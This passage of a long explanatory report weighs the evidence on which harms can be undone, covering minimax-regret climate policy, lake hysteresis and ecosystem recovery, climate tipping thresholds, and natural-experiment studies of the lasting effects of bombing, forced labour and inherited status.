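| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow cuts | 10 | 100 | 28 | 50 |
| Fast cuts | 30 | 50 | 34 | 20 |

Slow cuts cost less on average, but fast cuts minimise the maximum regret. If the severe model is right, slow cuts cost 50 more than necessary, whereas fast cuts never cost more than 20 extra.

Rennels and colleagues built 100 models by combining five scenarios for society, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five damage functions. They found the best policy for each model, then tested every policy in every model, with a pure time preference of 0.5% and a μ of 1. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the policy that does best on average. It keeps expected peak warming between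 1.8°C and 2.6°C, depending on the model, compared with up to 5°C across all the policies.

Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the optimum caused, on average, roughly four times as much regret as emitting the same amount less than the optimum. The largest regrets arose when warming lowered economic growth, as in the formula from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. Dietz and colleagues had already written in 2022 that the latest evidence did not support pure growth damage. A supporter of minimax regret can reply that growth damage is worth insuring against even if it is only possible. But someone still has to decide which models are plausible enough to include. In the example, both rules would favor slow cuts if the severe model were left out.

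Rennels and colleagues also report that the policy with the lowest average regret ends emissions in 2050. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the result does not depend on the worst case, because minimising average regret is mathematically the same as minimising average cost. In the example, the average regrets are 10 and 16, which differ by 6, just as the average costs do. The 2050 date probably differs from the later one because the search for the lowest average regret covered only the 100 candidate policies, which did not include the policy from averaging.

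The study also fixes each policy at the start, so the planner cannot speed up or slow down as the damage becomes clearer. It therefore leaves out quasi-option value. It omits most tipping points too, although its sea-level calculation allows for a rapid breakup of Antarctic ice.

Minimax regret can also deal with disagreement about discount rates. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, describes earlier work with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad that applied the rule to several climate models and a range of discount rates. Each combination of model and rate has its own best policy, and the planner looks for one that is never very far from the best. Manski prefers this to averaging because nobody has a convincing basis for weighting the climate models equally, and because people disagree about discount rates for ethical as well as factual reasons. Rennels and colleagues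 report that the analysis supported a rate of 2%, which is also the median recommendation in the expert surveys.

The method's result still depends on which discount rates the interval includes. Regret is measured as a present value, so failing to prevent a permanent loss causes far more regret at a low rate than at a high one. Including a very low rate can therefore change the result substantially, even if few people accept that rate.

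Manski also points out that the analysis measures welfare by the present value of world output and ignores how income is distributed. A climate policy that left a poor region permanently poorer would score the same as one that imposed an equal monetary loss on rich countries.

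## Field evidence on which ecosystem and climate changes can be undone

The economists who simulated tipping points mostly assumed the damage would be permanent. Field researchers can check some of these assumptions by following lakes, forests and reefs after people reduce the pressure on them. Shallow lakes are a good place to begin because people have polluted, cleaned up and deliberately altered so many of them.

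### Hysteresis in shallow lakes

Suppose a clear lake receives phosphorus from farms and sewage. It stays clear until the yearly load passes 10 units, then turns green and murky. If the town cuts the load to 9, the water stays murky. It clears only when the load falls below 4. Between 4 and 10, the lake stays in whichever state it was already in.

If removing each unit of load costs £1 million a year, a town whose load is about to reach 11 can keep the lake clear for about £1 million a year. Once the lake has turned cloudy, the damage can still be reversed, but clearing it costs more than £7 million a year. The extra cost is temporary, because the town could later let the load rise again as long as it stayed below 10.

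Scheffer explains in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001) how feedback tends to keep a shallow lake either clear or murky. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold the mud in place, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae. Murky water blocks the light the plants need. Without plants, waves and bottom-feeding fish stir up the mud, and other fish eat the exposed zooplankton, so the algae multiply.

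Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, 1.5 metres deep on average, lost its plants and clear water and later regained both. According to Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, the plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only when it was below 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load by about two thirds. Algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud. Plants first came back in the shallows. After commercial fishing had greatly reduced the bream, the whole lake cleared in 1996, 17 years after the cut.

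Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot prove what caused the recovery, but a computer model fits their explanation. In *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, the simulated lake can be either clear or murky at phosphorus loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre a day. Lake Veluwe's load after 1979 was about 2.7, within this range. The thresholds differ from lake to lake, so the match may be partly luck. For loads well between the two thresholds, *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) suggests changing the food web directly, as the bream fishery did, which may be cheaper than removing more phosphorus.

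Experiments on whole lakes give stronger evidence about causes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes one in which researchers gradually added a few dozen largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake full of small fish and left a neighbouring lake alone. The bass bred, the small fish declined, and by late summer 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and algae. Adding the bass had reorganised the food web, but the researchers did not test whether removing them would restore it.

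In another experiment, reported by the University of Virginia, researchers slowly fertilised a lake and stopped when they detected warning signs. Algae quickly declined, while a lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. This suggests that prompt action can prevent a bloom, but it is weak evidence about whether lakes that have been murky for decades can recover.

### Delayed recovery and the search for thresholds

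A lake can also recover slowly without hysteresis, because phosphorus from years of pollution builds up in the mud and leaks back into the water after the inflow has improved. *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading*, by Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, compared 35 lakes and found that most reached a new phosphorus level within 10 to 15 years. But the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) describes modelling in which most measures of water quality lagged behind phosphorus cuts for the first 40 to 50 years.

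For the first decade after a cut in a lake's nutrient load, an official may be unable to tell whether recovery is delayed or hysteresis is keeping the lake degraded. The official can wait out a delay, but overcoming hysteresis requires cutting the load further or changing the food web.

Hysteresis may be less common than textbooks suggest. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes had two stable states, averaging several years of data should separate them into a clear group and a murky group. Instead, the averages fell along one continuous pattern. Phosphorus alone explained about 83% of the variation in algae over five years, though only 99 of the lakes had enough data for the five-year test.

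Davidson and colleagues also measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, rather than water clarity. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll fell soon after phosphorus did, but the water stayed murky, mainly because of mud. Algae could therefore follow phosphorus closely in most lakes even if some of those lakes had trouble regaining their plants and clear water.

To look for thresholds in other ecosystems, one team combined 36 meta-analyses with more than 4,600 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If some ecosystems had crossed a threshold and others had not, responses should have become more varied as the pressure increased. The team found a significant change in variation in only eight of the 36 data sets, and none showed two distinct groups of responses. But when the team simulated ecosystems with built-in thresholds, moderate random variation hid them. The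 result is better evidence that thresholds are hard to detect than that they are rare. Other ecologists still consider thresholds common, though difficult to predict (*Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists*).

The lack of a threshold should not reassure regulators much. Some responses in the combined data were large even under weak pressure, so there may be no safe level of pollution to aim for. A gradual change can also be permanent, as when a species loses a few breeding pairs every year until none are left.

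### How completely ecosystems recover

*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) analysed 400 studies of recovery from farming, logging, mining, oil spills, nutrient pollution and altered water flows. The studies included 5,142 measurements, such as bird numbers or soil carbon. For each one, the researchers compared the damaged site with its earlier condition or, more often, an undisturbed site nearby.

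Jones and colleagues found that ecosystems improved in every category but rarely recovered completely. The median recovery rate was 2.9% a year. A site that regained 2.9% of its original loss each year would recover in about 34 years, but they found that recovery tends to slow down, so that estimate is probably too optimistic. If the site instead regained 2.9% of the remaining loss each year, a tenth of the original loss would remain after 78 years. Half of their measurements covered no more than ten years of recovery.

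Active restoration, such as replanting, also did not consistently work better than ending the disturbance. Restoration may still be useful, since only 16 of the studies compared the two approaches directly, and in the others people may have chosen to restore the sites least likely to recover alone. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that spending on restoration will bring a fast recovery.

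Results for water are especially discouraging. Stockholm University's *Nutrient pollution "diets" work, but they take time* describes a synthesis of 89 studies, which found that lakes and coastal areas had regained less than half of their baseline condition 20 years after people acted to reduce nutrient pollution. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* covers 281 streams or stream sites and finds that restoration did not consistently bring back functions such as nitrate uptake. But only one of the nine functions studied differed significantly between damaged and healthy streams, so there was often little to restore.

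Even when an ecosystem recovers completely, the losses during its recovery remain. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, measured these losses with data from 3,035 plots. On average, recovering ecosystems had 46–51% fewer organisms than undisturbed ones and 27–33% less species diversity. If a wetland takes 40 years to recover and averages half its usual number of birds over that time, the loss is equivalent to 20 years without birds. A developer who promises to restore a wetland later should have to make up for this loss too. The findings overlap with those of Jones and colleagues because the two teams shared several members and started from the same literature search.

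### Recovery times from years to millennia

The times below assume that people have stopped the damage. They are rough, because recovery depends on the place and on what has survived.

| Change | Time to recover | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phosphorus in a polluted lake | Often 10–15 years, sometimes decades | Cost, and phosphorus stored in the mud |
| Overfished stock | Years to decades | Biological, and the cost of not fishing |
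| Number of tree species in a tropical forest | Often within 50 years | Biological |
| Mix of tree species in a tropical forest | 120 years to several centuries | Biological |
| Coral reef | A decade or more after the water cools | Physical, then biological |
| Sea level | Centuries to millennia | Physical |
| Ice sheet | Millennia | Physical |
| Extinct species | Never, with present technology | Biological |

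Fisheries can recover because the remaining fish can breed, but a badly depleted stock may take a long time. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 and did not reopen it commercially until 2024. Cost is also often an obstacle, since a government may have to support fishing towns for years while a fishery is closed.

Recovering tropical forests regain their diversity faster than their original mix of species. *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* reports that, across 16 groups of organisms, abundance and diversity regained more than 90% similarity to old-growth forest within 30 years, but the mix of species regained only about 75%. In West Africa, *Regenerating forests around Taï National Park sustain biodiversity despite constrained floristic recovery* reports that tree diversity reached about three quarters of its old-growth level within 40 years, while the mix of species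 took more than 40 years to get about halfway. Rare trees can take much longer. In Panama, they had not fully returned after 120 years, according to *Incomplete recovery of tree community composition and rare species after 120 years*.

Dead wood, which many insects and fungi need, may take about 70 years to build up again, according to *Ecological Constraints on Tropical Forest Recovery Challenge the “Long-Term” Vision*. An official who sees a green canopy in a satellite image could therefore declare a forest restored decades before its dead wood has recovered.

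A species can sometimes return after it has vanished from the wild. Hunters killed the last wild Arabian oryx in 1972, but zoos had kept a breeding herd, and conservationists released animals in Oman ten years later. A species cannot be restored this way if no living animals, seeds or usable cells survive. Evolution can restore the number of species over millions of years after a mass extinction, but the new species differ from those lost.

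Ice and oceans respond slowly to warming. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC estimated with low confidence that sea level would rise by about 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming were limited to 1.5°C, and by 2 to 6 metres at 2°C. Cities can spend money on higher walls to reduce the damage, but no known technology could rebuild an ice sheet within a few generations.

### Temperature thresholds in the 2025 assessment

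The most complete recent assessment of these changes is the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, edited by Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues. The world has already warmed by about 1.3–1.4°C, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*.

| System | Estimated threshold | Confidence and present state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-water coral reefs | About 1.2°C | Regional tipping is probably under way |
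| Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | Around 1.5°C | High confidence that thresholds exist; at risk since at least 1°C |
| Amazon rainforest | Below 2°C if deforestation continues | At risk of widespread dieback |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Around 2°C | Likelihood uncertain; collapse possible even at present warming |

Scientists can be highly confident that a threshold exists but much less sure of its temperature. In 2022, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet between 0.8°C and 3°C, with a best estimate of 1.5°C. For the Atlantic circulation, their range was 1.4°C to 8°C and their best estimate was 4°C, about twice the figure in the 2025 report. Because that estimate roughly halved in three years, it is a reason for caution but a weak basis for an exact deadline.

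The evidence is strongest for coral reefs, because people can observe them dying. The report describes the bleaching of 2024–25 as the worst on record. Bleached corals have lost the algae that feed them, and many die if the heat lasts. The Global Fund for Coral Reefs' summary of the findings describes near-total reef collapse as virtually certain even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C, unless the world then cools. Small refuges may survive, according to the University of Exeter, and their corals could help other reefs regrow.

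Reef recovery is therefore limited by temperature while the water is too warm, and by biology once it cools. Less overfishing and nutrient pollution would make reefs more resilient, but Lenton and colleagues expect permanent losses unless warming falls below 1.5°C and towards 1°C. Local action could achieve more in the Amazon, where deforestation is one cause of the risk and Brazil and its neighbours can stop it without waiting for the rest of the world to cut emissions.

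The evidence on the Atlantic circulation comes mostly from models, because direct measurements cover only a short period. Lenton and colleagues think recent modelling supports the existence of a threshold but call the likelihood of crossing it uncertain. A collapse would also affect other systems. The circulation is involved in 45% of the interactions between tipping systems that they assessed, and most of those interactions are destabilising.

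### When a threshold can be passed briefly

Overshoot means that warming exceeds a target, such as 1.5°C, and later falls back below it. Whether a system survives an overshoot depends on how fast it responds to warming as well as how hot the climate gets. A reef can lose most of its corals in one very hot summer, so even a short overshoot can be disastrous. An ice sheet melts slowly and may survive if temperatures fall soon enough.

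The final temperature can matter more to an ice sheet than the peak. As a simplified example, suppose an ice sheet can no longer recover after 200 degree-years above its threshold, such as 200 years at 1°C above it or 400 years at 0.5°C. An overshoot that averages 0.3°C for 80 years uses up 24 degree-years, so the ice sheet can still recover. If the temperature then stays 0.1°C above the threshold, the remaining 176 degree-years run out after another 1,760 years.

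This is why Lenton and colleagues set different limits for fast and slow systems. Fast systems determine how high the temperature can safely peak, while slow ones determine how long an overshoot can safely last and where the temperature must eventually settle. To limit the risks, the researchers want warming below 1.5°C before 2100 and below 1°C in the longer run. But most of the systems would add to global warming once they tipped, making it harder to cool the planet again.

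Some losses would remain even if that cooling succeeded. Species that died out during the overshoot would not return, and the sea would stay higher for centuries because the ocean releases heat slowly and ice sheets take a long time to regrow. A reef could recover if enough coral survived nearby. Two overshoots with the same final temperature may therefore leave very different permanent damage.

### Short records and unreliable warnings

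Nobody can prove from a short record that a change is permanent. The lake in the earlier example, with a 2% chance of recovering in any one year, would probably still be damaged after 20 years but would probably recover within a century.

Longer records help, but they don't settle whether a loss is permanent. Jones and colleagues found that sites that had been recovering for longer were not noticeably closer to complete recovery. This suggests that time is not the only obstacle, although those sites may have started with worse damage. To be confident that a loss is permanent, researchers usually have to know the mechanism that prevents recovery. For example, biologists don't need long records to know that an extinct animal species won't recover, because no animals are left to breed.

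Researchers also hope to detect thresholds before a system crosses them. Near a threshold, a system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose x is a lake's distance from its normal level of algae on a given day, and

x tomorrow = φ × x today + random shock

Far from the threshold, φ might be 0.5, so half of a disturbance is gone after a day. If φ rises to 0.9, losing half takes about a week. The variance of x is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so it becomes about four times as large. Slower recovery and larger swings are therefore possible warning signs that the threshold is near.

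In the bass experiment, Carpenter and colleagues saw warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Sediment from another lake contains traces of "flickering" between clear and murky water that occurred years before the final shift, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. But Carpenter's team had nearly ideal conditions, because they changed their lake slowly, measured it daily, and could compare it with an undisturbed neighbour.

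Most lakes have less thorough monitoring, and O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, are much less optimistic about the method. A run of storms can produce a false alarm by causing larger swings when no threshold is near. A sudden flood of sewage can push a lake across a threshold before any signal appears.

False alarms matter most when real shifts are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 lakes are close to a shift, and a test detects 80% of them but also raises an alarm for 20% of the others. It identifies four of the five lakes, misses one, and gives 19 false alarms. If protection always works, acting on all 23 alarms is worthwhile only if saving a lake is worth at least 5.75 times the cost of protecting one. A temporary limit on fertiliser might meet that threshold, but closing every farm in the area probably would not.

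### Reversibility in a ranking

Officials who rank ecosystem damage should score the parts of an ecosystem separately. A single score for "tropical forest" would combine tree diversity that may return in 50 years, a mix of species that may take centuries, and perhaps a frog that lives nowhere else. For each part, officials should also record what recovery would require and how likely it is within the planning period. They should distinguish parts that have not recovered in 20 years from parts that cannot recover, and give uncertain thresholds as ranges.

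Separate scores can also make urgent action cheaper. Suppose a government cannot afford both to clean up a murky lake and to buy a whole forest before loggers arrive. It can clean up the lake later, but logging could wipe out a frog species found nowhere else. If the frog's habitat covers only 300 hectares, the government may be able to buy those now and still afford to start on the lake.

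## Historical evidence on the persistence of war damage and inequality

It is much harder to tell whether an old war made a region poor than whether a frog species has died out. The earlier examples were based on the assumptions that a civil war leaves a region unstable for 60 years and that a lottery for farmland still affects the winners' grandchildren. Economists have tested assumptions like these by looking for old events that struck some places and spared others for reasons unrelated to those places' prospects.

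### How a natural experiment works

Comparing bombed towns with towns that escaped can be misleading, because air forces choose their targets. If they mostly bomb ports, the bombed towns may be richer than the others 60 years later simply because ports are good places to do business. A natural experiment reduces this problem because which places suffer is close to random.

The American air war in South Vietnam created a natural experiment on the lasting effects of bombing. Military planners gave each village a security score, which they rounded to a whole number. A village that scored 3.49 might count as a 3 and one that scored 3.51 as a 4. Villages just below a cut-off then received more bombs than those just above it. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, later differences between them probably come from the bombing.

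Suppose planes struck the villages just below the cut-off in 40% of months and those just above it in 20%, and incomes today are 5% lower in the first group. Then

effect of bombing = difference in income / difference in bombing = −5% / 0.2 = −25%

This is the estimated loss for a village bombed every month, compared with one never bombed. The estimate assumes that harm is proportional to bombing and that the rounding affected incomes only through the bombing.

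### Bombed places that recovered

The best-known evidence of recovery comes from Japan. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein followed 303 cities after the Allied bombing of the Second World War. They measured the gap between each city's share of the national population and its usual share, and estimated how much of that gap persisted from one period to the next. Almost none of it persisted between 1947 and 1960, so the typical city regained its relative size within 15 years. When they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, recovery was about three quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965.

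Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier growth trend. In the worst-hit cities, government reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of the 55% to 96% population growth between 1947 and 1960. According to *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before.

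Davis and Weinstein think bombed cities recovered because they kept natural advantages such as a coast, a river or a plain. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that central Hiroshima was again the city's main economic hub within five years, but that natural and other observable advantages do not explain why. People may have gone back partly because they expected others to. If so, recovery is less certain than the Japanese record suggests, since a war can destroy that expectation more easily than it can destroy natural advantages.

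Small differences between neighbourhoods can also persist after a city as a whole has recovered. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research finding that the Tokyo neighbourhoods hit harder by firebombing still had slightly worse social and economic outcomes decades later.

Vietnam is a harder test, because a very poor region may be unable to save enough to rebuild. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts. About 70% of the bombs and other munitions fell on a tenth of the districts. In Quang Tri province, near the border between North and South, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Foreign powers had drawn that border at the 17th parallel in 1954, so Miguel and Roland used distance from it to isolate differences in bombing that had little to do with local prospects.

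Miguel and Roland found no lasting effect of the bombing on poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density by 2002. Heavily bombed districts had consumed somewhat less in the early 1990s but then caught up. The state had invested more in these districts in the early 1980s, which probably helped. In a 2023 corrigendum, Miguel and Roland fixed an error that had placed the districts about two degrees too far north, and reported that the findings were largely unchanged.

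Miguel and Roland compare Vietnamese districts with one another, so their method misses any harm the war did to all of them. In 2005 the average income was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand. They suggest that Vietnam might be much richer today without the war, although Vietnam and Thailand differ in many other ways.

### Villages that did not recover

*The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (Van, 2026) uses the rounding of security scores to compare villages rather than districts, and its results are gloomier. An average amount of bombing raised the share of people in low-skilled jobs in 2018 by about 10 percentage points and cut incomes by more than half, even among people born after the war. Van found no lasting effect on population or education. A district can therefore look normal on average while some of its villages remain far behind.

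The size of the income loss needs confirmation, because Van also estimates that bombing raised village poverty by only 5.6 percentage points. If incomes really halved, families that started with between one and two times the poverty line would have fallen below it, so there can have been few of them. Even on these estimates, the damage is not permanent, since Van expects the effect on jobs to disappear after 1.3 to 1.6 generations, or roughly 33 to 40 years if a generation is 25 years.

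Riano and Valencia Caicedo (2024) found in *Collateral Damage* that the secret US bombing of Laos from 1964 to 1973 was still causing harm almost fifty years later. Areas bombed one standard deviation more heavily had 7.1% lower output per person. They identify unexploded bombs as the main reason.

Cambodia provides a way to test that explanation, because bombs were less likely to explode when they landed on soft soil. *The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities* (Lenhart, Norris and Ta, 2026) compares villages on either side of the edges of bombed areas, separately for soft and hard soil. Soil type was unrelated to where or how heavily the United States bombed.

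More than thirty years later, villages with soft soil on the bombed side had worse health, lower incomes and poorer infrastructure than their neighbours on the other side. Those with hard soil did better than their neighbours on all three. The differences in women's health were small, about 7% of a standard deviation worse on soft soil and 6% better on hard soil. Lenhart and colleagues suggest that where the bombs had exploded, people could rebuild safely with newer technology. The comparison covers people who survived or were born later, not the tens of thousands of civilians who died, so the gains do not make the bombing beneficial even on hard soil.

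In their model, unexploded bombs act like a tax τ on productivity. The long-run stock of tools, buildings and irrigation is proportional to

(1 − τ)^(1/(1 − α))

where α, the responsiveness of output to this stock, is about one third. If τ is 10%, the stock and the village's output both end up about 15% lower, because farmers who earn less also invest less. The actual loss is larger. Lenhart and colleagues estimate that the danger reduces agricultural output by 27%.

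In *How War Changes Land*, Lin (2020) explains that farmers who fear hitting an unexploded bomb avoid work that is risky today and brings returns only later. The soft soil that stops bombs from exploding is often the most fertile. Lin found that heavier bombing was associated with less rice on highly fertile land but made almost no difference on poor land.

### Harm to children

War can also do lasting harm to people in places that recover. Miguel and Roland cite research showing that German cities, like Japanese ones, largely regained their relative populations after the Second World War, though a later study found that some may have settled at a new size. In *Children of War* (2014), Mevlude Akbulut-Yuksel found that Germans who were of school age during the war in cities with average destruction completed 0.4 fewer years of schooling, grew up about a centimetre shorter and earned 6% less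 as adults.

Some of the harm reaches the next generation. Akresh, Bhalotra, Leone and Osili (2023) studied the Nigerian civil war of 1967–1970 by comparing people of different ages and ethnic groups. Women who were growing up in the war zone at the time ended up shorter and with less schooling, and their children were less healthy. A later programme of free primary education reduced the loss of schooling but could not restore the lost height. Van cites a 2025 study by Halbmeier and Schröder, which found that descendants of people born in heavily bombed parts of Germany had less wealth in the early 2000s. Van points out that some of them may have less simply because the house they would have inherited was destroyed.

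### Whether one civil war leads to another

Bombing studies measure the damage after a war ends, but regional instability can also last because fighting starts again. The political scientist Barbara Walter counted 103 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2009, and 57% of them had at least one more. The economist Paul Collier calls this a conflict trap, in which war makes a country poorer and poverty makes another war more likely.

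How quickly countries relapse into war is less certain. Policymakers used to quote an estimate by Collier and Anke Hoeffler that nearly half of countries return to war within five years of a war ending. Astri Suhrke and Ingrid Samset pointed out in *What's in a Figure?* (2007) that the estimate was flawed and that Collier and Hoeffler had since reduced it to slightly above 20%.

Repeated wars do not prove that one war causes the next. Suppose 20 fragile countries each have a 50% chance of civil war in any decade and 80 stable ones have a 5% chance, whatever happened before. In the first decade, 10 fragile and 4 stable countries go to war. In the second, the chance of war is

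(10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.05) / 14 = 37%

for those 14 countries and about 10% for the other 86. A country that has had a war is more than three times as likely to have another, even though war has changed nothing. Preventing the first war in a fragile country would leave its risk of a second at 50%.

In *Does Conflict Beget Conflict?* (2004), Walter found some support for this objection. Living standards and access to political participation predicted renewed war better than what had happened in the previous war. But war lowers living standards, so controlling for them may remove part of the effect being studied. Nobody has found a natural experiment for civil wars as convincing as the rounding of security scores, and both explanations are probably partly true.

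Outsiders can reduce the risk of renewed war in either case. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) estimates that peacekeepers cut it by more than half. Peacekeepers tend to go to more difficult conflicts, so a simple comparison of conflicts with and without them would understate their effect. If Fortna is right, a forecast of 60 years of instability depends partly on whether anyone sends peacekeepers.

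### Forced labour in Peru and the African slave trades

Some institutions seem to have affected incomes for much longer than wars have. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the *mita*, the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Every community on one side of a boundary had to take part, while all those on the other side were exempt.

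Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts near the part of the mita boundary that crosses the Andes in southern Peru. Altitude, ethnic composition and the taxes people had paid just before the mita began were similar on both sides. Almost two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was around 25% lower on the mita side, and the share of children who were stunted (very short for their age) was about 6 percentage points higher. The evidence on stunting is stronger because it comes from a census of schoolchildren, while the consumption survey covered far fewer districts.

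Dell's explanation centers on large private estates, which Spain restricted in mita districts because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Elsewhere, landowners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. Their estates broke up in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads. Mita districts have fewer roads and more subsistence farming. The realistic alternative to large estates in Peru was small farmers whose land the state did not protect, so Dell does not conclude that large estates are good for the poor in general.

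Karakas (2025), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining MITA*, re-estimated the effect with machine learning, which allows for more complicated relationships between geography and income. The estimated effect was larger than Dell's and varied more from place to place.

Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) combines shipping records with documents on slaves' ethnic origins to estimate how many people traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900. Countries that lost more people for their size are poorer today. For a country with a typical income of $1,249 in 2000, losses one standard deviation lower are associated with an income of $1,864, about 50% higher.

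Nunn found that the more densely populated and probably richer areas lost the most people to the slave trades, which is evidence against the idea that traders took more people from places that were already poor. To help isolate the trades' effect, Nunn also used each country's distance from the overseas slave markets, since planters did not choose the Caribbean for its position relative to poor parts of Africa. Raids weakened states and set neighbours against one another. In 2011, Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon reported that people from the hardest-hit ethnic groups still trusted their neighbours, relatives and local governments less. The country comparison covers only 52 countries, which differ in many ways, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of neighbouring Peruvian districts.

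### Family status in Florence over six centuries

Inequality can also persist within one city. According to ProMarket, the economists Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes wrote in 1986 that almost all earnings advantages disappear within three generations. Barone and Mocetti (2020) tested this in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* by linking people in Florence's 1427 tax records to taxpayers with the same surnames in 2011.

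They found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that people whose surname had 1% higher earnings in 1427 earn about 0.04% more today. People with a surname at the 90th percentile in 1427 now earn about 5% more than those with one at the 10th. The difference in property wealth is more than 10%. VoxEU's *What’s your (sur)name?* suggests access to elite professions as one channel, since the descendants of lawyers, bankers, doctors and goldsmiths are more likely to work in such professions.

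The result is surprising because ordinary estimates imply that almost nothing should be left. The Stone Centre puts the elasticity between one generation and the next in Italy at almost 0.5. If each generation passed on half its advantage, only about a millionth would survive twenty generations. One explanation is that families pass on an underlying status that a person's income only partly reflects. Suppose the elasticity over n generations is c × b^n, where b is the share of that status passed on each generation. To get 0.5 after one generation and 0.04 after twenty, b must be about 0.88 and c about 0.57. The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued for a similar pattern, with b at 0.7 to 0.8.

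People who share a surname do not always share an ancestor, and the data omit families that died out or left Florence, but Barone and Mocetti report that their results hold up when they check for both problems. In any case, a 5% difference in earnings after six centuries is historically striking but much less urgent than a 25% gap in consumption between neighbouring districts.

### Chance patterns and vanished effects

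Studies of persistence usually compare places, and neighbouring places resemble one another, so they are not independent observations. Schötz found the same problem in the retracted climate study. Suppose a study covers 100 districts in ten valleys, and the districts in each valley are almost identical. The true margin of error is then about 3.2 (√10) times what a standard calculation gives. A result that looks conclusive, at four standard errors from zero by the standard calculation, is actually 1.3 standard errors away and could easily be due to chance.

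Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable in each with spatial noise, which is random numbers that are similar in nearby places. In most cases, the noise explained modern differences at least as well as the real history did. In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied simple corrections for geographical trends to 25 studies. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, have since developed further tests of this kind.

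Defenders of this research can point to evidence that random patterns would be unlikely to produce. Dell shows that the estates were concentrated outside the mita area in 1689 and still were in 1940, which connects the old system to the modern roads. Nunn and Wantchekon found that distance from the coast predicts trust in Africa but not in regions without a slave trade. Lenhart and colleagues moved their bombing boundaries to false positions, and their results held up. These checks make a real effect more likely, but they don't establish its size. Karakas's larger estimate for Peru doesn't answer Kelly's criticism either, because a regional pattern can still look like an effect of the mita in a more flexible model.

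Researchers also have less reason to study effects that vanished. Suppose 100 old events were equally well documented and 20 still affect incomes. If tests detect 80% of the real effects and give false positives for 5% of the other events, researchers will find 16 real effects and 4 false ones. If journals publish only those findings, all 20 published results will show persistence, although 80 of the 100 events no longer affect incomes.

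On the blog Broadstreet, a researcher describes a study of forced labour in Peru, including the mita, that found an effect that later disappeared. Communities under forced labour lost more of their population at first, but the decline reversed after a century, and they had recovered before independence. The researchers did not look for present-day effects because they saw no reason to expect any from institutions that had collapsed before 1800. Their result is compatible with Dell's, since a district can regain its population and still be poor.

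### Unrepairable and unrepaired harm

Harm can persist because it is irreversible or only because nobody has repaired it. An unexploded bomb in a Cambodian rice field has been dangerous for fifty years because nobody has removed it, but a woman who grew up hungry during the Nigerian civil war will stay shorter than she would have been, whatever anyone does. A historical study that measures how long a harm lasted usually can't show whether it is irreversible, unless someone has tried to repair it.

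Mozambique was heavily mined in 1992 and free of mines by 2015. *Landmines and Spatial Development* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2025) tracked economic activity there using satellite images of lights at night. Activity rose after clearance, but not in the years just before it, and not where teams investigated land and found no mines. According to London Business School's *Clearing landmines for growth*, full clearance raised local development by about 6%, and the benefit to the whole economy was two to three times as large because clearance reopened roads and railways. The Star Tribune reported that the US government credits the clearance it paid for in Laos with reducing casualties from 300 a year to fewer than 50.

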